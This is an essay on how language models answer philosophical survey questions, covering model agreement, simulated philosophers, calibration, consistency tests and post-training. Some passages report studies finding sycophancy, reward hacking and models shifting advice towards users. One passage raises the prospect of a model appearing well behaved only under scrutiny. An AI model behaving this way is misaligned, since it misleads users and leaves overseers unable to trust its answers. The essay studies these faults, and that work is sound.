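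| Should you push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save five? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% | 22% |

### Models that agree with each other

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the survey to various models. The university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that most of them often agreed on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised him, since companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models preferred vegetarianism or veganism to eating meat, while 48% of philosophers think eating meat is permissible in ordinary circumstances. Freeborn also thought the models' answers resembled the views of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, and of "Bayesian rationalists", who stress reasoning with probabilities. He warns against calling the answers beliefs, because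 a model may be playing a role and may change its answer under pressure in conversation.

An informal survey posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 shows how uniform the answers can be. Several models answered each of the questions five times at their default temperature. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the strongest models in the survey, took one box in Newcomb's problem every time. Every model accepted a priori knowledge in every run.

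In Newcomb's problem, a player faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. Someone with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already filled the boxes, and put in the million only if they expected the player to take one box. If the prediction is right with probability r, whichever choice the player makes, the average winnings are

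one box: r × $1,000,000

two boxes: (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever r is above 0.5005. Two-boxers reply that the money is already in place and the player can no longer change the prediction, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. The two camps agree about the rules and the arithmetic but disagree about whether the value of a choice includes what it reveals about the prediction or only what it causes.

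A person apparently doesn't need to observe anything to know that 7 + 5 = 12 or that no bachelor is married, the usual examples of a priori knowledge. Critics answer that mathematics is part of our overall theory of the world, so experience could in principle count against it. The survey raises the possibility that models accept a priori knowledge because they arguably lack sense data. But a model that learned from philosophical writing could also accept it simply because that is the majority view.

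Perhaps, then, the models just give the most common expert answer. An earlier informal test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, offers some support. In January 2025 it asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, how they would answer "if you had opinions". One model's answers included diverting the trolley and the views that truth is correspondence with the facts, that vagueness comes from language, and that there is no privileged present moment. Each of these four is the most common answer among philosophers.

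Newcomb's problem doesn't fit this explanation, because more philosophers take two boxes than one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* lists 17 groups of philosophers in which at least as many chose one box as two. One-boxers led by 112 to 100 among supporters of virtue ethics and by 84 to 67 among communitarians in political philosophy. Majorities this small don't explain why a model would choose one box every time. The models may have learned the preference from online writing about AI, where one-boxing has many supporters, or they may be following the calculation above. Researchers could test the second explanation by telling the model that the predictor does no better than a coin toss. The calculation then favours two boxes, so a model that was following it should change its answer.

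The LessWrong survey also compares the models with philosophers on other questions. The models accepted that there is a hard problem of consciousness (explaining why physical processes come with experience at all) 90% of the time, compared with 62% of philosophers. They favoured revising racial categories 83% of the time, compared with 32% of philosophers. In the trolley cases, no model in any run refused to divert the trolley or chose to push the man, though more than a fifth of philosophers would push him. Models also tend to agree on politics. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) note in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* that recent studies have found that most commercial models give consistently liberal answers to ethical and political questions.

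Agreement between models is weaker evidence for a view than agreement between independent thinkers. The models learned from overlapping text, and their developers trained them to be helpful in similar ways. If that text favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, ten models may all one-box because of it.

### Five choices out of five

A model that chooses one box in every run may still be uncertain that one-boxing is rational. If it always picks the option it considers more likely to be right, it will choose one box every time whether it gives one-boxing a 60% or a 99% chance of being the rational choice.

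Five runs are also too few to establish how consistent the model is. If it chooses one box with probability q on each run, it will choose one box in all five with probability q⁵, which is 59% when q is 0.9 and 33% when q is 0.8. This probability falls below 5% only when q is less than about 0.55, so the result doesn't rule out a model that would choose two boxes in a third of a longer series of runs.

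The percentages for models and philosophers measure different things, because asking Claude Opus 4.6 a question five times is more like asking one philosopher five times than asking five philosophers. A philosopher who accepted a priori knowledge in 2020 would probably accept it every time if asked repeatedly, which would give 100%. The 73% in the table reflects disagreement between philosophers, each of whom may be certain of their own answer.

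The 73% also doesn't measure philosophers' average confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 philosophers accept a claim and 40 reject it, and everyone is 70% sure of their own answer. Their average confidence in the claim is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%. If everyone is 95% sure, the average is 59%. The survey's distinction between accepting and leaning gives a rough idea of individual confidence, but respondents didn't give probabilities. Asking models to choose from the same options doesn't produce a stated confidence either.

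### Simulating 277 philosophers

A model whose own answers are uniform might still be able to predict how philosophers disagree. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) tested this by having models imitate particular philosophers. It used 277 public profiles from PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, and these philosophers' answers to the survey's 100 questions. Each philosopher had answered about 19 questions on average, for a total of 5,281 answers.

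The prompt for each philosopher described the model as a professional philosopher at a certain institution. It included the place and year of the philosopher's doctorate, up to five areas of specialisation and up to eight areas of interest, but no name. The model then chose from the survey's options. Shi and Haupt converted each answer to a number, with 0 for reject, 0.25 for lean against, 0.5 for agnostic, 0.75 for lean towards and 1 for accept. They calculated the variance of the answers to each question and averaged these variances.

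| Source of the answers | Average variance | Share of possible answers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Human philosophers | 0.062 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 67% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 49% |

The human variance, 0.062, was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models'. Human answers were typically 0.25 from the average, or one full step on the scale, compared with 0.16, about two thirds of a step, for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave all the simulated philosophers the same answer on ten questions. The project's web page, *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gives a wider gap, with variances of 0.071 for the humans and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models.

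The models also exaggerated the connection between philosophers' specialisms and their views. Some connections are real, and GPT-5.1 reproduced one of them. In the full PhilPapers Survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accept or lean towards belief in God, 61 points more than among other philosophers. But four models predicted that philosophers of biology would favour the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism and survives as long as the organism does. On average, they predicted 43 points more support for this view among philosophers of biology than among others, whereas the full survey shows no significant difference. Among the 277 philosophers, the difference was 11 points, but fewer than five of them were philosophers of biology, too few for a reliable comparison.

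Shi and Haupt suspect that the models were matching words, in this case "biology" in the profile with "biological" in the answer. In another example, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason in the full survey. In the models' answers, the difference was 69 points.

Real philosophers' answers to different questions are also correlated. For example, those who think the mind is physical tend to be atheists, with a correlation of about 0.5. For each pair of questions, Shi and Haupt compared the correlation among the simulated philosophers with the correlation among the real ones. The models reproduced the real correlations poorly. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a similarity of only 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match.

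Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 3,434 pairs of answers to prefer a philosopher's actual answer over its reverse. After training, the overall distribution of correlations between questions was closer to the human one. However, the variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and the number of questions on which the model gave the same answer for every philosopher rose from seven to 15.

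#### What temperature 0 does to disagreement

Shi and Haupt ran every model at temperature 0, so each reply was essentially the model's most likely one. This setting can remove disagreement that the model represents correctly. If 60 of 100 philosophers with identical profiles accept that the mind is physical and 40 reject it, the variance of their answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that had learned this split perfectly would assign 60% to "accept" and 40% to "reject", but at temperature 0 it would write "accept" all 100 times, with a variance of 0.

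More generally, the variance among philosophers has two parts:

total variance = variance between profiles + variance within profiles

A model that gives one fixed answer per profile has no variance within profiles, so one should expect lower variance even if the model has exact information about how philosophers are divided.

Temperature 0 can also exaggerate the specialist effects. If the word "biology" in a profile raises the model's probability for the biological view from 45% to 55%, its answer flips, so a 10-point change in probability becomes a 100-point change in answers. The experiment shows that models at this setting make poor substitutes for a panel of philosophers, which was Shi and Haupt's main concern. To test whether the models represent the disagreement among philosophers, researchers would need the token probability of each option, or many samples per profile at a normal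 temperature. Shi and Haupt list the effect of temperature as a question for future work.

The paper mentions other limits. Philosophers with active online profiles may differ from those without, and 74% of this sample were North American, compared with 50% in the full survey. The real philosophers skipped most questions, probably the ones they had thought about least, while the models answered many more.

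Some models seemed to favour one strength of opinion. "Lean towards" made up 55% of Qwen's answers, and "agnostic" made up 54% of Mistral's. Both models were imitating the same people on the same questions, so at least part of the difference must come from the models' own habits of answering, even if either answer can look suitably modest on a hard question. This is some evidence for the learned-style reading, but only for small models playing a role.

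### What a match with philosophers would show

Suppose that 60% of philosophers accept a claim and a model also assigns it a probability of 60%. The model may have memorized the survey results, which are public, as some models memorized the life tables in LifeEval. Even if it hadn't, a model trained on enough philosophy could estimate how popular a view was without representing whether it was true.

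Researchers who use the survey as an answer key must also decide how to score a model against it. One option is to count the majority view as correct, in which case a well-calibrated model would side with the majority on 60% of the claims to which it gave 60% confidence. The other is to compare the model's confidence with the share of philosophers who accept each claim. For example, 62% of philosophers accept that there are moral facts. A model that gives this claim 60% is 2 points from the philosophers' share, but 40 points below the 100% that would score best if the majority view counted as correct.

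The share of philosophers who support a view depends on whether the total includes those who gave some other answer. Leaving them out raises support for moral facts from 62% to 70% and for one-boxing from 31% to 44%.

#### The case for deference

Most people defer to doctors about medicine, and philosophers know the arguments about free will or moral facts better than almost anyone else does. If their training makes them even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, their opinions are evidence. Suppose that each philosopher is right with probability s, independently of the others, and that the claim starts at even odds. If A philosophers accept the claim and B reject it, the odds in its favour become

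odds = (s / (1 − s))^(A − B)

With s = 0.51 and a split of 600 to 400, the odds are about 3,000 to 1. A model that accepted these assumptions should be more than 99.9% sure of the claim. A confidence of 60% would be far too low, even though it would match the share of philosophers who accept the claim.

Few people would accept that conclusion, because philosophers don't form their opinions independently. They read the same books and learn from one another's students. If the 1,000 opinions contained only as much information as ten independent ones, split six to four, the odds would be 1.08 to 1, or 52%. If philosophers were right 49% of the time, the original calculation would give odds of 3,000 to 1 against the claim. The appropriate confidence depends on the split, s and the degree of independence, and the survey gives only the split.

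One can arrive at 60% by averaging the opinions of philosophers who are each completely certain, giving everyone equal weight. This method treats the group's opinion as a mixture of its members' opinions and ignores the possibility that agreement between them is itself evidence. A model that used one of the several other rules would not be miscalibrated for that reason alone.

#### Selection and shared mistakes

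It is also not obvious which philosophers to treat as the experts. Of all philosophers surveyed, 19% accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The specialists have studied the arguments most closely, but religious people may be more likely to enter the field, in which case the specialists' agreement reflects what they believed beforehand. Nonspecialists avoid that bias but know less about the subject. The survey can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of selection, so it gives no reason to prefer either figure.

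Similar doubts apply to the survey as a whole. Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers completed it, and its questions come almost entirely from Western, mainly English-language philosophy. A model also trained on Buddhist or African philosophy might reasonably disagree with the respondents about personal identity.

Adding more questions doesn't average out the experts' errors, because their answers to different questions are correlated. Many philosophers hold that reality contains only the kinds of thing that science studies, and they also tend to think that the mind is physical and that there is no God. If they are wrong about the first claim, many may be wrong about the other two as well. A score over 100 survey questions would therefore depend heavily on a few broad assumptions, even though it would seem to rest on 100 separate tests.

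The survey's organisers say it isn't clear whether philosophy converges on the truth, and they don't claim that the survey's results are a guide to the truth. When asked how much progress philosophy makes, 47% of respondents answered "a little" and 42% "a lot".

#### A claim that is simply true or false

A model that gives 95% to the claim that there are moral facts has a better Brier score than one that gives it 60% if the claim is true, and a worse score if it is false. The 60% is much closer to the share of philosophers who accept the claim, but agreement with philosophers doesn't show whether the claim is true.

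Comparing models with experts still has some uses. If a model assigned 99% probability to a view that philosophers are evenly split on, and could offer only arguments they already know, its confidence would need explaining. Researchers can also check, across many questions, whether a model is less confident where experts are more divided. For example, 80% of philosophers accept that there is an external world, but they divide almost evenly on whether abstract objects such as numbers exist (38% for, 42% against). A model that was equally confident about both would be ignoring relevant information about expert opinion. Passing this test would show only that the model's confidence tracks how much philosophers disagree, which it can learn as a fact about them.

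### Claims that may be neither true nor false

Both keys assume that every claim is true or false, which some philosophers deny. Non-cognitivists hold that a sentence like "eating meat is wrong" expresses an attitude, as a cheer or a boo does, rather than describing a fact. About 21% of the philosophers in the survey accept or lean towards this view. In its simplest version, the sentence is neither true nor false, so if a model gives it 70%, that number can't be the probability that it is true. It might instead measure the strength of an attitude.

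The claim that there are moral facts is a claim about morality rather than a moral judgement. A non-cognitivist would normally call it false, but would say that moral judgements are neither true nor false. Researchers who score a model on "ethics questions" should therefore separate the two kinds.

The problem also arises outside ethics. Suppose a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy on Mars from new matter. In the survey, 35% of philosophers said the traveller survives and 40% said the traveller dies. Someone could hold that once we know everything about the two bodies and their memories, all that remains is to decide how to use the word "survive". If so, more information wouldn't make a model's confidence more accurate.

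A model's confidence could allow for this possibility, as it could for questions that may have no answer. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the claim about the traveller is either true or false, and would be 60% sure of survival if it knew that. It should give 48% to "the traveller survives", 32% to "the traveller dies", and 20% to neither being true. The first two add up to only 80%, so a test that compares confidence in a claim and its opposite would have to distinguish incoherence from leaving room for a third answer.

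## Consistency tests where no answer key exists

Agreement with philosophers doesn't show that a model's confidence is right, and most philosophical questions have no better answer key. But researchers can check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. If a model gives 60% to the claim that there are moral facts, some answers to related questions would conflict with that number whether or not the claim is true. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, and in 28 they checked consistency. Snoswell and his co-authors want the field to rely less on reference answers, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions.

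### Repeating, rewording and negating a question

The easiest test is to ask the same question again. A model that gives 60% on one try and 20% on the next has no stable confidence. A harder test is to reword the question. "Are there moral facts?" and "Are some moral claims true whatever anyone thinks of them?" mean the same thing, so a model's average answer to each should be the same. Passing both tests doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, because a model that gives 60% for every question would also pass.

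Asking a model about a claim and its negation can reveal inconsistency, as when it gives 60% to both "there are moral facts" and "there are no moral facts". The usual way to show what is wrong with such probabilities is to treat them as prices. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to a claim and 0.55 to its negation, and a ticket on each pays $1 if its statement is true. A bettor who treats these probabilities as fair prices will pay $1.15 for both tickets. Exactly one pays out, so the bettor loses $0.15 whichever statement is true. If the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.40, the bettor would lose $0.15 by selling both tickets for $0.85 and then paying out $1.

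The Brier score leads to the same conclusion without relying on a bet about moral facts, which nobody could settle. With probabilities of 0.60 that there are moral facts and 0.55 that there are none, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.55² = 0.4625 if there are moral facts and 0.6² + 0.45² = 0.5625 if there are none. Lowering both probabilities by 0.075, to 0.525 and 0.475, reduces the totals to 0.451 and 0.551. The new pair is better whichever answer is true. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a general proof that incoherent probabilities can always be improved in this way.

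A total below 100% is sometimes defensible, because a model may assign some probability to a claim being neither true nor false. That possibility can't justify a total above 100%.

### Rival theories and conjunctions

A model that always says 50% passes the negation test, because its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 100%. It fails when a researcher asks about three theories that exclude one another. For example, the researcher could ask separately whether consequences, duties or good character make acts right, and define the three theories so that at most one can be true. Their probabilities can then add up to less than 100%, since all three theories could be false, but not to more, and this model's add up to 150%.

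Another test uses conjunctions. The probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability of either one, and it can't be less than the sum of the two minus 100%. If a model gives 70% to the claim that moral facts exist and 60% to the claim that the mind is physical, it must give "both" between 30% and 60% to be consistent. People often break the upper limit because a more detailed story sounds more plausible. A model that gives every claim the same probability never breaks either limit, so this test doesn't help detect a model that always says 50%.

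Implications between claims also provide a consistency test. Evidential decision theory, which values a choice partly for what it reveals, is usually taken to recommend taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. A model that accepts this implication should be at least as confident that one-boxing is right as it is that the theory is true, since one-boxing could be right for other reasons.

| Way of answering | Repeat or reword | Negate | Three rival theories | Conjunction |
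|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | Passes | Fails (120%) | Fails (180%) | Passes |
| Always 50% | Passes | Passes | Fails (150%) | Passes |
| 60% to a claim, 65% to that claim and another | Passes | Can pass | Can pass | Fails |
| One third to each of three theories, two thirds to each denial | Passes | Passes | Passes | Can pass |

The last row adapts an example from Li and colleagues, who point out that such answers satisfy every rule in their set of tests but convey nothing about the question. The tests can also fail to distinguish between more informative answers. A model passes whether it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the existence of moral facts and 0.4 to their absence, or 0.3 and 0.7. The rules of probability limit how the numbers relate to each other, but many very different sets of numbers satisfy them.

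### How far two systems break the rules

Models often fail even these tests. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models' probability judgements were often incoherent, with systematic errors similar to people's.

Li and colleagues tested two newer systems in September 2026. Jev is a commercial model that replies to a question with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an open language model, which they ran with its reasoning mode turned off. They used 160 items about whether one sentence follows from another or what a medical abstract supports. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They measured Qwen's confidence both by token probability and by asking it to state a number.

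| Result | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a pair's total from 100% | 6.4 points | 29.3 points | 12.2 points |
| Pairs with over 50% for both statements | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with under 50% for both statements | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average total for the three labels | 114% | 71% | 103% |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs when the researchers measured its confidence by token probability, but it more often accepted both when they used its stated confidence. These errors run in opposite directions, so some of the incoherence comes from how the researchers measured confidence.

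Random variation explains little of Jev's error. Li and colleagues sent every question to Jev twice and calculated that the totals of a coherent system with the same variation between replies would miss 100% by only 1.3 points. Jev's totals missed by an average of 14 points when its confidence in a label was between 30% and 70%, and by 2 points when it was at most 10% or at least 90%. If other models are also less coherent when they are less sure, their probabilities for disputed philosophical claims may be especially incoherent.

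The test also revealed a calibration error without an answer key. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the average probability for a label should be 33%, but Jev's was 38%. The same calculation would work for rival philosophical theories if everyone agreed that exactly one of them was true. It would show that a model's confidence was too high on average, but not which theory it overrated.

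These figures may not apply to the strongest models. Li and colleagues mention another study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

### Counterarguments

Presenting a counterargument is a stricter test, because the model has to respond to reasons, but it is also harder to score. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that moral facts exist, and a user points out that cultures disagree about morality. This objection is well known, so a model that had already taken it into account should hardly change its estimate. A new and powerful argument should change the estimate a lot. A model could fail this test by stubbornly keeping its answer every time or by always changing it to agree with the user.

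Researchers can test a model's consistency without judging the arguments by presenting the same ones in a different order. For example, 60% confidence corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. If one argument doubles the odds and another divides them by three, the result is 1 to 1, or 50%, in either order.

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in 48,000 simulated conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The conversations started from 200 dilemmas in which two values conflict, half from everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. A scripted user described the situation, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the two reasons, whether they came in one message or two, and whether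 the user stated a view. In some conversations the user also chatted about the weather or raised a new problem that mattered to the decision.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the four models, rated each reply from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). People also rated a sample of the replies, and the model's ratings were identical to theirs 86% of the time.

Talk about the weather had no effect. In the everyday dilemmas, relevant new problems moved the advice by as much as 0.66 on average. The models therefore responded to relevance to some extent, which would not happen if their advice were just a fixed manner of speaking. But three of them also moved towards the user's stated view, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no reliable shift towards the user's view. Changing the order of the reasons reversed the recommendation in 13% to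 22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting the reasons between two messages reversed it in 10% to 24%.

The reversals probably make the problem look worse than it is. The dilemmas have no obvious answer, so a model that leans slightly one way can change sides after a tiny shift. Tennant and colleagues also used a single random seed, so they could not measure how often advice would reverse if nothing changed. But random variation would favour the earlier reason as often as the later one, and all four models gave more weight to the later reason when the two came in separate messages.

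The shift towards the user's view is harder to judge. Tennant and colleagues treat that view as morally irrelevant, but a user who knows the people involved may have good reasons for it that the prompt leaves out, in which case a small shift could be reasonable. Any consistency test requires deciding which differences between prompts should change the answer.

The researchers compare an inconsistent model to one that claims 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. The contradiction exposes a fault without anyone reading the model's working. A model that answered 5 both times would pass the consistency test, even though both answers are wrong.

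### Does consistency go with competence?

Consistency would be a more useful measure if consistent models also tended to reason well. In a preliminary experiment described on his blog, Caspar Oesterheld tested whether they do. He reasons that people who disagree about a philosophical question often agree on how the answers to two related questions should fit together, and that models could check many such relations automatically.

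He used a dataset called LMCA, in which models act as judges and rate critiques on conceptual topics. A ranking error shows how badly a judge's ratings order the critiques compared with the dataset's own ranking. Oesterheld had models produce 398 slightly reworded critiques, approved each one by hand, and collected 20 to 40 ratings of every version. For each pair, he calculated

inconsistency = [(x̄ − ȳ)² − (s²ₓ + s²ᵧ)/n] / V

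Here x̄ and ȳ are the average ratings of the two versions, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ are the variances of the individual ratings, n is the number of ratings per version, and V is the variance of the judge's scores across the whole dataset. Subtracting the middle term removes differences due to chance. If individual ratings have a variance of 0.01, two averages of 20 ratings typically differ by about 0.03 even when the judge treats the versions identically. Dividing by V stops a judge that gives every critique nearly the same score from looking consistent. Oesterheld notes that this division also rewards a judge for using many extreme scores.

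| What varied | Number compared | Correlation between inconsistency and ranking error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, with one outlier removed | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5 Nano's prompt and temperature | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| Claude Haiku 3's prompt and temperature | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

Less consistent judges tended to make more errors, but the relationship was weak. With the outlier included, the correlation across models fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant, although the rank correlation stayed at about 0.35. General ability may explain much of the relationship, since a more capable model could be better at both tasks. A commenter on the post says that consistency across rewordings rises clearly with capability, but reports surprisingly low consistency between asking which of two things has more of some quality and asking which has less.

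The GPT-5 Nano result is more informative because the model stayed the same. Oesterheld likens it to a crude form of training in which someone tries random prompts and keeps the most consistent one. A correlation of 0.24 means differences in consistency account for only about 6% of the variation in ranking error, so choosing prompts this way would help a little on average and often fail. The finding didn't clearly replicate with Haiku 3, and Oesterheld could not collect more results because Anthropic has retired the model.

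He also needed LMCA's ranking to calculate the errors. The experiment offers some evidence that consistency tracks competence where such a ranking exists, but using consistency on questions without one assumes that it tracks competence there too.

### Training models to be consistent

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency directly. Ordinary training scores each reply separately. A model that praises a plan to a user who likes it and criticises the same plan to a user who doesn't may score well both times, and only a comparison exposes the fault. One of their proposals is to maximise

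ordinary training score + λ × consistency score

where λ sets how much consistency counts. A language model can supply the consistency score, since checking whether two answers agree is often easier than producing a good answer.

A model could earn a perfect consistency score by being too vague to contradict itself. Pres and colleagues would therefore keep the ordinary score as well, because it rewards helpful and specific answers. This works less well in philosophy, where a high score for a specific answer may mean only that the human or model grader agreed with it. They also concede that too much consistency could make a model rigid where it should respond to context, and say they don't want perfectly consistent models. They treat calibration as a kind of consistency between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, but note that the model can't calculate its accuracy without an outside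 source of truth.

Training of this kind can also make a model's answers consistent while leaving them wrong. Suppose a model gives 90% to the claim that there are moral facts and 50% to its negation. Training could move these numbers to 90% and 10%, to 70% and 30%, or to 50% and 50%. All three pairs pass the negation test, and which one the model ends up with would depend on details of the training unrelated to morality.

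In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute's Africa and Mani (2026) looked for such effects in 108 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the models to have particular faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In one, the model wrote three answers and was trained on the one whose tokens it gave the highest average probability. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But it usually increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

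The researchers hypothesise that training for agreement removes faults that come and go but strengthens stable ones. But in further experiments, much of the change seemed to come from training a model on its own output, whether or not anyone had selected that output for consistency. None of the seven methods enforced the rules of probability. Some favoured answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed, while others had the model revise or score its own reply. The study is therefore good evidence that consistency training can make a model worse, but only indirect evidence about how it would affect confidence in philosophical claims.

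Pres and colleagues acknowledge the sycophancy result and accept that a model could become coherent by following a policy of appearing well behaved under scrutiny. They argue that deception is harder to sustain across many related questions, so a rich enough set of tests should make it easier to detect.

### Whether moral truths fit together

The hope that consistency will lead a model towards the truth depends on truths supporting one another. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, finds this idea in a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that true things are connected while lies are not. In geography, for example, someone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris, and a false claim about either city will eventually contradict true ones. Queloz compares this to a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false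 story, which is exposed when it contradicts something the detective has established independently. Philosophy has few independently established facts, so a false but coherent story could go undetected there much longer.

Queloz's main argument is that truths about values may not fit together even in principle. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, which can conflict, and that no common scale or general rule settles every conflict. If an honest answer would hurt a friend, for example, honesty requires telling the truth and kindness requires keeping quiet. A conflict between two beliefs about geography is a sign that at least one is wrong, so confidence in them should fall, but two conflicting ethical claims may both be correct. The claim of kindness still holds for someone who tells the truth, and it is appropriate for them to regret overriding it. Removing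 one of the two claims to make a model consistent would distort its picture of morality.

Some philosophers deny that duties can truly conflict. Utilitarians hold that the only basic obligation is to bring about the most good, so apparent conflicts have a solution. Kantians hold that nobody can have a duty they are unable to fulfil, so if two apparent duties can't both be met, at least one of them isn't a real duty.

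A pluralist can also accept the rules of probability. The negation of "you ought to tell your friend" is "it is not the case that you ought to tell your friend", which is also true when telling is optional. "You ought not to tell your friend" is a different claim. If real dilemmas exist, both "ought" claims can be true, so a model can coherently give 90% to "you ought to tell" and 80% to "you ought not to tell", provided it gives 10% to the negation of "you ought to tell". A test that treats the two claims as negations of each other would wrongly fail a pluralist model, and training on it would push the model towards the view that real dilemmas don't exist.

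This reply doesn't answer all of Queloz's argument. Even if careful tests are fair to pluralists, a model can infer less from each moral truth if moral truths don't imply one another. Correcting its view about honesty might then not help it correct its views about loyalty or fairness, so consistency training would be less likely to improve its moral judgement overall.

### Comparing one model with another

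Peer prediction compares answers from different sources when nobody can check them. It began as a way of paying people for honest reports. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) gives the example of hospitals labelling medical images that have no confirmed diagnosis. Each hospital's payment depends on how much information its labels share with another hospital's. Careful labels share more information than careless or random ones because both hospitals looked at the same images.

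A simple version of peer prediction takes the rate at which two respondents agree on the same question and subtracts the rate at which their answers to different questions match. Suppose two models each call half of a set of claims true and agree on 80% of the claims. Their answers to different claims, paired at random, would match 50% of the time, so each model scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Two models that call everything true always match in both comparisons, so they score 0. Unlike the repetition and rewording tests, this test penalises constant answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate language models and reports that the method resists deception.

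The method works only if respondents agree because they responded to the same facts. Language models can also agree because they learned from the same text, as they may have on Newcomb's problem, and they would then score well even if their shared answer was wrong. In the extreme case, two copies of one model that each call half the claims true would agree on every claim and get the top score of 0.50. Using models from different companies reduces this problem only to the extent that their training differs.

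## How training shapes stated confidence

Similar training may lead models from different companies to agree on a philosophical question and to sound equally sure of the answer. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes its own replies, each reply receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

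### Why predicting text can produce calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by researchers at Apple, proposes an explanation for why the agreement among a base model's sampled answers matches its accuracy, even though nobody trains base models to be calibrated. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and use the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated over meanings if, for example, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions with 70% confidence.

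The training penalty for a base model is the logarithmic score, applied to the text that actually comes next. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its favourite answer 70%, but the text contains that answer only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60%, and raising the other answers in proportion, changes the average penalty by

−0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = −0.023

So a miscalibrated model could reduce its penalty with a simple adjustment. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the penalty. They assume, with partial results but no proof, that training finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn.

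The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict its own answers. It writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall it must change its probabilities from the first token. It can do this when asked for the capital of France, but on a long mathematics problem it can't predict which answer it will reach until it has done the working. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason step by step. It doesn't extend to models trained by reward, because the argument depends on the logarithmic penalty.

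The results of more than 650 experiments largely matched these predictions. The experiments tested models from four families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, regardless of size. They became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples.

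Many post-trained assistants were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The abstract of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (ICLR 2026) attributes miscalibration to instruction tuning in general. However, in a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the version fine-tuned on example replies was better calibrated than one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This fits the theory, since fine-tuning on examples uses the same logarithmic penalty as base training.

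Rewarding right answers can make a model more accurate while making its samples a worse guide to its uncertainty. Suppose that answer A is right on 60% of a group of similar questions and answer B on the other 40%. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them. If it always gives A, it is right on 60%. The reward therefore pushes sampling agreement towards 100%, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

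The theory covers a base model's calibration only on questions that resemble its training text, and the researchers expect it to fail on a test built from common misconceptions. A base model's answers about moral facts might therefore match what people write, whether or not those people are right.

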